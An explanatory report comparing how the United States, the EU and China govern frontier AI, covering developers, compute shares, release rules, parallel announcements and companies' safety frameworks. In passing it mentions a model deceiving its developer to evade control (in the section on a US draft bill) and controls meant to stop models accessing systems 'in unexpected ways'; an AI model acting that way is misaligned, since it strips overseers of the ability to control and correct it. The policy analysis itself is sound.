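# Uncoordinated AI development in the United States, Europe and China, and the governance problems it creates

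## Who is developing advanced AI, and what is uncoordinated about it?

The United States, China and the European Union all want advanced artificial intelligence, and each governs it under its own laws. They have not agreed on a timetable for developing it or a limit on how capable systems may become, and a danger that one of them tests for before release may go untested in another. UN News (2026) reported, when the United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first assessment, that nearly all the leading general-purpose models come from American and Chinese companies. Europe depends heavily on foreign models.

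A general-purpose model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and code. It can write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks for a user. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months as better ones are released.

Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all domains. An American rule on "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software.

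### The developers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have the most computing power among frontier developers. All five are American or have American parent companies, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, which means that each company holds its models' weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does) on machines it controls, and customers send requests over the internet.

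The best-known Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone in any country can download, run and modify. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a comparison from June 2026, identifies four Chinese developers whose open-weight models are close behind the frontier: DeepSeek, Z AI, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi.

The divide between closed and open-weight models does not fully match the divide between American and Chinese developers, however. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Moonshot released its latest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a closed model in late October. The independent tester Artificial Analysis listed it as proprietary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and ranked it fourth in the world. Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November.

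Publishing a model's weights reduces its developer's ability to limit misuse. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), forty experts rate that ability as "maximum but currently insufficient" for a closed model. They rate it as almost none for an open-weight model, since anyone can retrain a downloaded copy for malicious purposes without the developer seeing it. Open weights also appeal to governments and firms outside the two leading countries, because they can keep their data at home and no foreign company can cut off their access.

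Europe's main independent developer is Mistral AI, of France. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce when France invited AI executives to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026. But Europe produces far fewer models than the United States or China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI data, counts 104 notable new language models from the United States in 2024–25, 62 from China, 9 from South Korea, 6 from Europe and 2 from the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these counts measure activity more than leadership. Europe is strongest further up the supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

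### How far apart they are

The gap is usually measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models on a common index of abilities and counts how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind, which put it about three months behind Kimi.

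These lags grow by a day every day until the next release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released, and shorter if counted from the launch of the closed version about eleven days earlier. Gaps in index points also fluctuate. In October, Artificial Analysis expected the release of Kimi's weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind again. Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, which may explain some of the difference.

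Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's own index, the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. It finds a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A model can do well on a public test because the answers were in its training data, so the longer figure deserves some weight, particularly for predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

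All these comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which a government worried about the true frontier would want to know about first. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models appear to be roughly three months behind the best public American ones on the measure most favourable to China, and perhaps considerably further behind on tests that are harder to prepare for. The commercial gap is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. For Europe, model counts and hardware are a better guide to its position than a lag in months.

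### Shares of computing power

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world, including Europe.

The closest European equivalent is in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve that uses the same kind of data and gives the EU 4.8%. Two other estimates are also near 5%, one in CaixaBank Research's *Differentiated strategies for governing AI* and one in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future. The estimates for China agree much less.

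| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations panel | Performance of the 500 largest known AI clusters, by location, 2025 | 75% | 15% | Part of the remaining 10% |
| Haag | Capacity of known AI supercomputers, to July 2025 | 74% | 14% | 4.8% (EU) |
| CaixaBank Research | AI computing capacity, estimated from Epoch AI data | About two-thirds | About 20% | 5% (EU) |
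| Europe 2031, by electrical power | Gigawatts of AI computing capacity, 2026 | Not given | About 11% | About 5% |
| Europe 2031, by performance | The same, in H100-equivalents | Not given | About 5% | Not given |

The comparison in the last two rows depends heavily on the unit. An H100-equivalent is the performance of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's computing capacity looks about twice as large when measured in gigawatts as it does in H100-equivalents.

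The Chinese data are also poor. Haag calls the indicators unreliable because China hides much of its capacity, and adds that smuggled chips may push the real total above the estimates. However, Chinese outlets reported in March 2025 that as much as 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were idle.

Even the American figure rests on a partial sample. The panel took its shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which found systems equal to 850,000 H100s in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world total, and warn that one additional system could shift the distribution noticeably. After checking the country shares against other data, they still regard them as broadly right.

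The share of AI compute located in a region can differ from the share its companies own or use, because a European company can rent machines in Virginia and an American company can own a cluster in Finland. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

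### Four things that governments can coordinate

Coordination means that governments or developers agree to adjust their decisions to one another's. They can coordinate on testing methods, legal rules, the pace of development, or the information they share about incidents and AI capabilities. People who call AI development "uncoordinated" often have only one of these in mind, and two countries can coordinate on one but not on the others.

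The United States and France have both taken part in G7 efforts to share information about AI, while their laws on it have diverged. In May 2026 the G7 countries updated a common framework under which AI developers report how they manage risk, and at Évian in June their leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents. That same month, Tanner and colleagues recount, President Trump signed an order on frontier models that expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing. France remained bound by the EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect in August.

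Countries can share methods for testing AI models without having the same laws about them. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative that calls on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models. The initiative is so far only an invitation. If a Brazilian institute accepted it, for example, Brazil and China could score a model in the same way and still disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to sell it.

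The best example of shared legal rules is in Europe. France and Germany both apply the EU's AI Act, and when the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, the delay covered both countries. The Act sets conditions for AI models and products but no schedule for how fast their capabilities may grow, and France and Germany have not agreed on one either.

There is no real example of coordination on pace among the three, only a hypothetical one. The United States and China could agree to suspend training runs above a certain size for six months, each enforcing the halt through its own law, without exchanging any information about incidents or test results. Such an agreement would be awkward because the four kinds of coordination are separable but not wholly independent. A halt "until models are safe" needs a test of safety that both sides accept, and each side would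 want some evidence that the other had stopped.

The United Nations panel finds little coordination of rules or tests at present: some countries' AI laws contradict one another, and evaluation standards are not comparable across borders. Part of this is deliberate. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes governments as differing on whether global harmonisation is desirable and on whose terms. Middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom favour common rules, preferably non-binding ones, while a government that expects to lead in AI has less reason to favour them.

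### Companies decide most releases

Companies usually decide whether to release an AI model, even though treaties are made between states. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the United Nations panel concludes that these firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and the release of new abilities. Companies also own a growing share of the hardware. Pilz and colleagues find that their share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

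Several leading developers restrict models that cross a danger threshold, but they define the thresholds themselves, and no outside body verifies them against a common standard. Governments mostly see what developers choose to show. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) to evaluate their models before release. The June order added a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Tanner and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the two schemes will connect, so testing is not fully coordinated even within one government.

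Three US companies failed to coordinate on pace in autumn 2026, although they operate under the same federal government. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Kimi launch that sides with Chinese developers, She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) mocks the three companies for taking turns at the top of the rankings while calling for brakes on frontier AI.

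A pause in flagship releases does not prove that developers are coordinating. From late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models. One account of this period discusses doubts about the developers' abilities and American measures against the copying of models, but mentions no agreement among the firms to wait.

How much freedom companies have to make their own decisions also varies by country. CERRE describes China's private AI firms as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives, and says US federal policy has moved somewhat in that direction since 2025. A promise from the Chinese government might therefore bind Chinese developers more directly than a promise from the US government would bind American ones, at least until Congress wrote the US promise into law.

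## How do the American, European and Chinese strategies differ?

Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing all say they want to prevent harm, promote innovation and protect national security. CERRE finds the same aims in every jurisdiction it studies, and traces the differences to which aims a government puts first when they conflict. Those differences matter most to a developer just before a release. In China, the developer must pass a security assessment and register the service before the public can use it. The EU sets legal duties but requires no approval. The US federal government asks for early access, which the developer can refuse.

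### The United States

The Trump administration wants American companies to lead in AI and other countries to buy their products. It also opposes international rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the February speech by the head of the American delegation.

Federal interest in the dangers of AI grew in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national-security risks then changed course.

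Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part can give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. The order sets no timing for public release, so the public may get the model later still.

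The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order is mainly about cybersecurity and continues a shift away from the Biden administration's concern with whether AI systems follow human values. The report also says that a dangerous model could escape review, for example if its developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

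Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, and that officials have not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, criticises the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime", while Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the reviews and the public to be able to question them. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked Trump in September to publish the text.

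The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends). They also promised outside audits and a review of their progress by an independent board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

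The companies agreed their first deadlines with the administration on 3 December. By the end of the month, each should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a public timetable for technical controls. These controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for the controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every date before its auditor has reported anything.

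State laws are the most specific binding rules for frontier developers in the United States. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described their common core as a requirement that major developers publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models.

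The administration has tried to override such laws. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces the conflict from 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's rules stay in force unless a court or Congress removes them.

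Congress has considered replacing state laws on frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that a discussion draft from June could displace three of them. The draft would be stricter than those laws in some respects and looser in others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of a safety incident does not require anyone to have been harmed, but it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade control. Bullock calls the draft the best federal proposal on frontier safety up to that point, but judges it harmful overall because it would remove so much state law.

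The frontier rules then became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July text would allow the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, and would give federal rules precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

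The sponsors have since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, reports that the new version, like its two main rivals, would not override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress had passed none of the three by early December.

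### The European Union

The EU puts safety and fundamental rights first and relies on one binding law for all its member states, the AI Act. The Act bans some practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The duties for models have applied since August 2025.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 of the Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

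The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Following the code is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't follow it must show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies when they offer models in the EU.

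The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and tell its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, left the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models in place. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules were delayed because the European standards bodies were unlikely to finish the technical standards for high-risk systems before late 2026.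 The Omnibus also bans AI tools that create intimate images of people without their consent, and this ban has applied since 2 December. A frontier developer planning a release therefore gained little from the Omnibus, which mainly gave more time to companies that build or use AI for sensitive decisions.

### China

China's government wants AI used throughout the economy and wants control over what AI systems tell the public. CERRE describes a consistent policy since the 2017 national AI plan, with a focus on developing AI that is now broadening to include spreading its use. The University of Turku comparison describes the legal method as "small steps and targeted cuts". Regulators write a rule for each new kind of service instead of waiting for a general AI law.

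The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, leads China's AI regulation. Its rules from 2022 and 2023 cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The 2023 measures on generative AI matter most when releasing a model. According to Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*, they apply to services for the public, require a security assessment before launch and make the provider responsible for the legality of what its model generates.

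China has recently added several rules to these measures. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one that makes it traceable. On 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national legislation for the first time. It commits the state to supporting research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline that requires AI organisations to set up ethics committees. Government departments organise an additional expert review of high-risk work, such as systems that can influence public opinion.

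Regulators enforce these rules. Local authorities have acted against unregistered AI services, and the CAC's regular "clean cyberspace" campaigns now cover the misuse of AI. China had written more than 50 AI standards by early 2026.

China's national economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up its work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In December these were still plans, so they did not bind developers.

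### One closed model, three releases

Suppose a company in California has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a closed frontier model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In December 2026 the company wants to offer the model to the public in California, Germany and China. The Chinese release is the least realistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China.

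US federal law does not require the company to test anything. The company can ask the NSA whether the model is "covered" and, if it is, hand over a version almost ready for launch. The government would then hold the model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, and Nolan reports that the company's own employees might have only limited access to it during that time. Officials may also test the model through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider national-security risks, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). California law does require the company to publish its safety framework and, when it releases the model, a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risks, but it sets no standard that the model has to meet.

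For the German release, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which could be before training ends. It must then test the model for systemic risks. If it has signed the code of practice, it also sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It can release the model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for a reply.

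The Chinese tests mostly concern what the model writes. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024 that later became the basis for a national standard, sets out the method. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Answers fail if they are discriminatory or incite people to overthrow the political system. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer. Neither pass mark measures how well the model can hack. The company then files its results with the regulators and cannot open the service to the public until they accept its registration.

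Both California and the EU require the company to report serious incidents after the release. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadlines in the EU code range from 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. In China, a company that discovers illegal content must stop the model from producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

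In June 2026, US officials decided that two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were dangerous. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, with penalties for non-compliance. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic said it had to cut off access to both models to comply.

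Two weeks later, the department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June. It had already reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, in a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

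The US government can therefore stop a release without a licensing law, but it did so with export controls, which were designed for another purpose. An export licence determines who may receive a model, but it gives developers no safety standard to meet in advance. Nobody outside the talks between Anthropic and the government could tell which safeguards had changed officials' minds.

The European procedure would be more predictable and probably slower. The AI Office would ask for documents and evaluate the model, and the Commission could then tell the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Chinese regulators could refuse to register the service or suspend it after launch. Neither the Commission nor the CAC could stop the company from serving customers in California.

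### The same model with open weights

If the company publishes the weights instead, some jurisdictions apply different rules before publication. After publication, every government loses most of its power to act, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

| Place | Before publication | If officials later judge the model dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No required review; the August framework reportedly leaves out open weights | Officials can restrict the developer's later releases |
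| California | The same published framework and risk summary as for a closed model | The state can fine the developer for breaking the disclosure rules |
| European Union | The same duties as for a closed model with systemic risk | The Commission can tell the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market |
| China | No registration for the weights alone; any company that offers the public a service built on them must register it | Regulators can suspend services that use the model in China |

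The EU has lighter documentation rules for open models, unless the model poses systemic risk. China's 2023 measures apply to services offered to the Chinese public, so they do not cover a Chinese developer that only puts weights online for users abroad.

The American gap is the hardest to reconcile with the government's own aims. Nolan observes that the August framework appears to exclude the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including them would have achieved little, because a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer its model to the NSA. Some American open-weight developers fear that the framework will lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

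### Why the strategies diverge

The strategies differ partly because the three industries differ. The leading closed-model developers are American, so strict federal rules would fall on American firms first. According to the University of Turku analysis, lobbying by technology companies has also long held back federal legislation. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, so binding duties on frontier models place a relatively small burden on European industry. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which affect many more European companies, including the small firms and start-ups on which the EU's AI sector depends. China's step-by-step method lets regulators respond to new products without holding back the whole industry. Chinese regulators have also used competition law against counterfeit DeepSeek websites to protect a domestic leader.

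Political systems affect what each government can do. Because Congress is deadlocked, American presidents have governed AI through executive orders, which their successors can cancel. Trump cancelled Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws. The EU can pass a law that binds all its members, but the law is slow to change because the Parliament and the national governments must both agree. Chinese ministries can issue joint rules within months, but companies may then have to answer to several departments at once, which raises compliance costs.

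The three governments also mean different things by security. The Trump administration is mainly concerned with cyberattacks and competition with China, and it has put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models count as dangerous. The AI Act exempts military and national-security uses, which remain with the member states, so the AI Office deals with risks to the public and the market. Beijing treats social stability as a matter of security, so its regulators check chatbots' political answers.

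The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the American system market-driven, the European rights-oriented and the Chinese state-led. These labels fit the written rules better than they fit what governments do. The restrictions on Anthropic, for example, were a forceful state intervention in the United States. Another scholar, Wenlong Li, objects that such labels hide the conflicts inside each system. The dispute between Washington and the states supports his objection, because a frontier developer in California has more binding duties than federal policy alone would suggest.

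### How much do they overlap?

The three strategies arguably have more in common than their leaders' speeches suggest. All of them concentrate their rules on higher-risk uses and ask for some form of transparency. According to the University of Turku analysis, they are most alike on labelling, where the AI Act, the Chinese measures and several American state proposals all require disclosure of AI-generated content. On frontier models, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. A company could probably use much of the same framework in California and the EU.

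American practice is also less permissive than American rhetoric. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, argues that the June order is formally voluntary but sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved, an arrangement that resembled the approval system the order disclaims.

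Governments use similar words for different tests. The NSA's benchmark measures whether a model can help to break into computer systems. The Chinese assessment checks whether a model's answers are acceptable, and the EU leaves developers to choose many of their own tests for systemic risk. A model could therefore pass the Chinese assessment and still raise concerns about hacking under the American one. The EU and China could not adopt the American benchmark because it is classified. The consensus on safety frameworks is also narrower than it appears. Its clearest legal examples are in the EU and a few American states, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

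The strategies overlap on labels and documents, but only weakly on tests of dangerous abilities. Governments could agree on a common format for incident reports without changing their laws much. To accept one another's safety tests, they would first have to agree on which dangers to test for, and the United States would have to share at least part of a benchmark it now keeps secret.

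## What has happened in parallel, and has competition weakened safety?

The three governments and their leading companies have several times made major AI announcements within weeks of one another. Such timing can reflect a race, as commentators often conclude, or separate deadlines that happened to coincide. The difference matters for any agreement, because a Chinese promise could change American decisions if Washington is responding to Beijing, but would have much less effect if each is following its own calendar.

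Dates alone do not show whether one event was a reaction to another or a coincidence. A stated reason helps, although people in Washington can cite the need to keep up with China in support of almost any policy. A changed schedule is stronger evidence when the earlier date was public, because anyone can compare the two. Leaked plans and court documents can show what decision-makers feared at the time. Knowing how long the work takes also helps, because a company can bring a launch forward by a week but cannot train a frontier model that quickly.

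### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek published the weights and charged much less than OpenAI for access. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

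Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had already said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January.

There is better evidence that R1 influenced a smaller decision, OpenAI's move to show users more of its models' reasoning. OpenAI had hidden most of that reasoning, while R1 displayed its own. Altman publicly credited R1 with the change, which began in early February.

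DeepSeek also put pressure on its Chinese rivals. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. Reuters took the unusual date as a sign of how strong that pressure was.

Trump began deregulating AI before the alarm over DeepSeek's R1, whatever he later said about China. He cancelled Biden's main AI order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. The next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, and on 23 January he signed an order on American leadership in AI. The alarm over R1 had not yet begun, and a plan as large as Stargate must have been in preparation before R1's release.

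R1 did provoke reactions, but the most impressive events of that fortnight were mostly not responses to it. The evidence is strongest for two reactions, a product feature and a holiday launch.

### Three clusters

The table lists the main events in three later clusters, with the most likely reason for each date.

| Date | Place | Event | What probably set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | EU | Code of practice for general-purpose models | Legal duties due to start on 2 August |
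| 23 July 2025 | United States | AI Action Plan | A 180-day deadline in Trump's January order |
| 26 July 2025 | China | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The annual AI conference in Shanghai |
| 2 June 2026 | United States | Executive order on frontier models | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April |
| 17–20 July 2026 | China | World AI Conference in Shanghai | Annual event |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus enters into force | High-risk rules due to apply on 2 August |
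| 23 October 2026 | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights on 4 November) | Unknown |
| 9 November 2026 | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably Anthropic's regular schedule |
| Mid-November 2026 | China | Qwen4-Max | Unknown |
| November 2026 | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Partly OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra |

#### July 2025

In July 2025 the EU, the United States and China published major AI documents within 16 days. Each date has a domestic explanation. The AI Act called for the EU's code of practice by 2 May, but the Commission published it late, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The American plan appeared one day after its 180-day deadline. China presented its plan at a conference that Shanghai holds every summer.

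*Winning the Race*, the American plan, tells officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference. The two governments were each responding to what the other had wanted for years, but there is no sign that either wrote its plan in response to the other's July document, and the EU code was not a response to either.

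#### June to August 2026

Trump's June order was a reaction, but to an American model, Anthropic's Mythos.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the American order in June. The Parliament and the national governments had to finish it before the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and they did so with six days to spare. The official reason for delaying the rules was that the technical standards were late. Worry about falling behind the United States and China also played a part, since the Omnibus belonged to a wider effort to make the EU more competitive by lightening its rules. The delay was loosely a response to rivals, but it would have happened without the American order.

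Governments competed for partners that summer. In late June the United States held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries signed a joint statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, and that ten new partners, including the EU, joined the initiative. About three weeks later, 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai to establish the organisation that Li had proposed. Tanner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that China wants to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Both projects date from 2025, however, so the short gap between the two meetings does not show that either host timed its meeting in response to the other.

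#### October and November 2026

The autumn cluster consists of model releases, where a race should be easiest to see. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models came out in the same month. The cluster was purely American and Chinese because Europe had no model near the top of the rankings that autumn.

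Anthropic cannot have built Fable 5.2 in response to Kimi in the five days after Kimi's weights came out, though it could have moved the launch. Its earlier releases suggest that it did not need to, because Fable 5.2 fits a regular schedule. Fable 5 came out in June, Fable 5.1 around 1 September if Raschka's count of days is right, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later.

Internal events partly explain OpenAI's timing. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September over safety problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra filled the gap. A Bloomberg headline called Alibaba's Qwen4-Max a "riposte" to American rivals, but that was the headline writer's word. Alibaba did claim that the model performed as well as theirs, which does little to explain why it chose that particular week.

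The developers certainly watch one another, and all of them train new models partly because their rivals do. But the public record contains no moved launch date or internal message that ties one of these autumn releases to another. Such evidence may yet emerge in court, since several American states are suing OpenAI over safety.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition can weaken safety without visibly changing a launch date. The clearest written evidence is in the companies' own safety frameworks, some of which allow the company to do less on safety if a competitor does.

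OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets more conditions than Fortune described. If another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

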